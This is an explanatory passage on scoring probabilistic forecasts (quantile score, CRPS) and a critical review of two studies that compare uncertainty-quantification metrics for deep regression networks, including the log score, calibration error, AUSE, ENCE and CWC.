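An evaluator can instead score the quantiles directly. For a 90th percentile, the quantile score adds 0.9 for each degree the outcome is above the forecast and 0.1 for each degree it is below. Twice the average of this score over all levels is the CRPS, so twice the average over a set of evenly spaced quantiles approximates the CRPS without assuming a density.

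### Two comparisons of uncertainty measures

Two groups of researchers have tested which measures work best for neural networks that predict numbers. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression* (Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared the log score with three alternatives. Calibration error measures how far the PIT values are from a uniform distribution. Spearman's correlation measures how closely the ranking of cases by stated uncertainty matches their ranking by absolute error. AUSE, the area under the sparsification error curve, measures how well discarding the most uncertain cases removes the largest errors.

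One study trained two kinds of network on four artificial datasets and, for one dataset, varied the size of the test set from 8 to 65,536 cases. Calibration error was the most stable of the four measures, and all of them had settled by about 1,000 cases. The paper's results section ranks the log score third for stability, but according to its conclusion the log score needs the most cases.

A stable measure can still reward uninformative forecasts. Calibration error, for example, is zero for a forecast that always gives the base rate. In a test on stereo images, Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues added noise until the average error rose from 1.0 to 5.5 pixels. The log score worsened, but AUSE improved and so did calibration error, which fell from 0.27 to 0.17.

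The log score also distinguished good forecasts from poor ones on a dataset with two peaks. A network that could predict only a single wide peak scored 0.81, compared with −0.65 for a network that found both peaks and −0.79 for the true distribution. The single-peak network's AUSE was nearly perfect, because its stated uncertainty matched the size of its errors. On another dataset, the training data had a gap covering 30 percent of the range. The networks' average log scores were 36 and 31, compared with −1.6 for the true distribution. These averages reveal a serious failure but provide almost no information about the cases outside the gap.

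In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison with 13 measures and 26 datasets. They first checked whether the measures ranked the datasets in the same order. The log score, CRPS and other accuracy scores formed one group, and measures of coverage and calibration formed another that sometimes gave nearly the opposite order. This is weaker evidence of inconsistency than they suggest, because a proper score also depends on how unpredictable each dataset is. A well-calibrated forecast of a very noisy quantity should do well on calibration and badly on the log score.

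The second test applied four methods for correcting stated uncertainty to the 16 real datasets. In nearly every case, at least one measure improved and another worsened. This result is more troubling than the first test's for anyone who reports a single measure.

They then distorted artificial predictions in known ways and counted a fault as detected if a measure worsened by at least 3 percent. The log score detected changes to the means but largely missed a 10 percent cut in every stated standard deviation. The 3 percent threshold explains much of this failure, because such a cut adds only 0.012 nats, less than 1 percent of a score of 1.4. Measures whose ideal value is zero have an advantage, because a small absolute change is a large percentage of a number near zero.

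The log score's success with the means is also doubtful. According to the paper's formulas, up to about 16 percent of the artificial predictions had almost no stated uncertainty, so any change to their means would produce enormous penalties. The predictions were also outcomes with random noise added, which made them too extreme, like the noisy forecaster's in earlier examples. Multiplying them by 0.9 could therefore make them more accurate, so some of the measures that showed an improvement may have been right. With noise of 7 percent of the outcomes' range, multiplying by 0.9 lowers the average squared error whenever the root-mean-square outcome is below about 30 percent of that range.

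Wibbeke and colleagues found two measures the most dependable. The expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) groups cases by stated uncertainty and compares the stated spread with the measured error in each group. The coverage width-based criterion (CWC) multiplies the average width of the intervals by a penalty if they contain too few outcomes. Wibbeke and colleagues recommend at least 500 to 1,000 cases, or about 100 per group. With 100 normal errors in a group, the measured error has a relative standard error of 7 percent, so a 10 percent fault in the stated spread is hard to detect in any one group.

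Neither ENCE nor CWC is safe to use alone. The base-rate forecast has an ideal ENCE in the long run, and zero-width intervals get the best possible CWC even if every outcome falls outside them.
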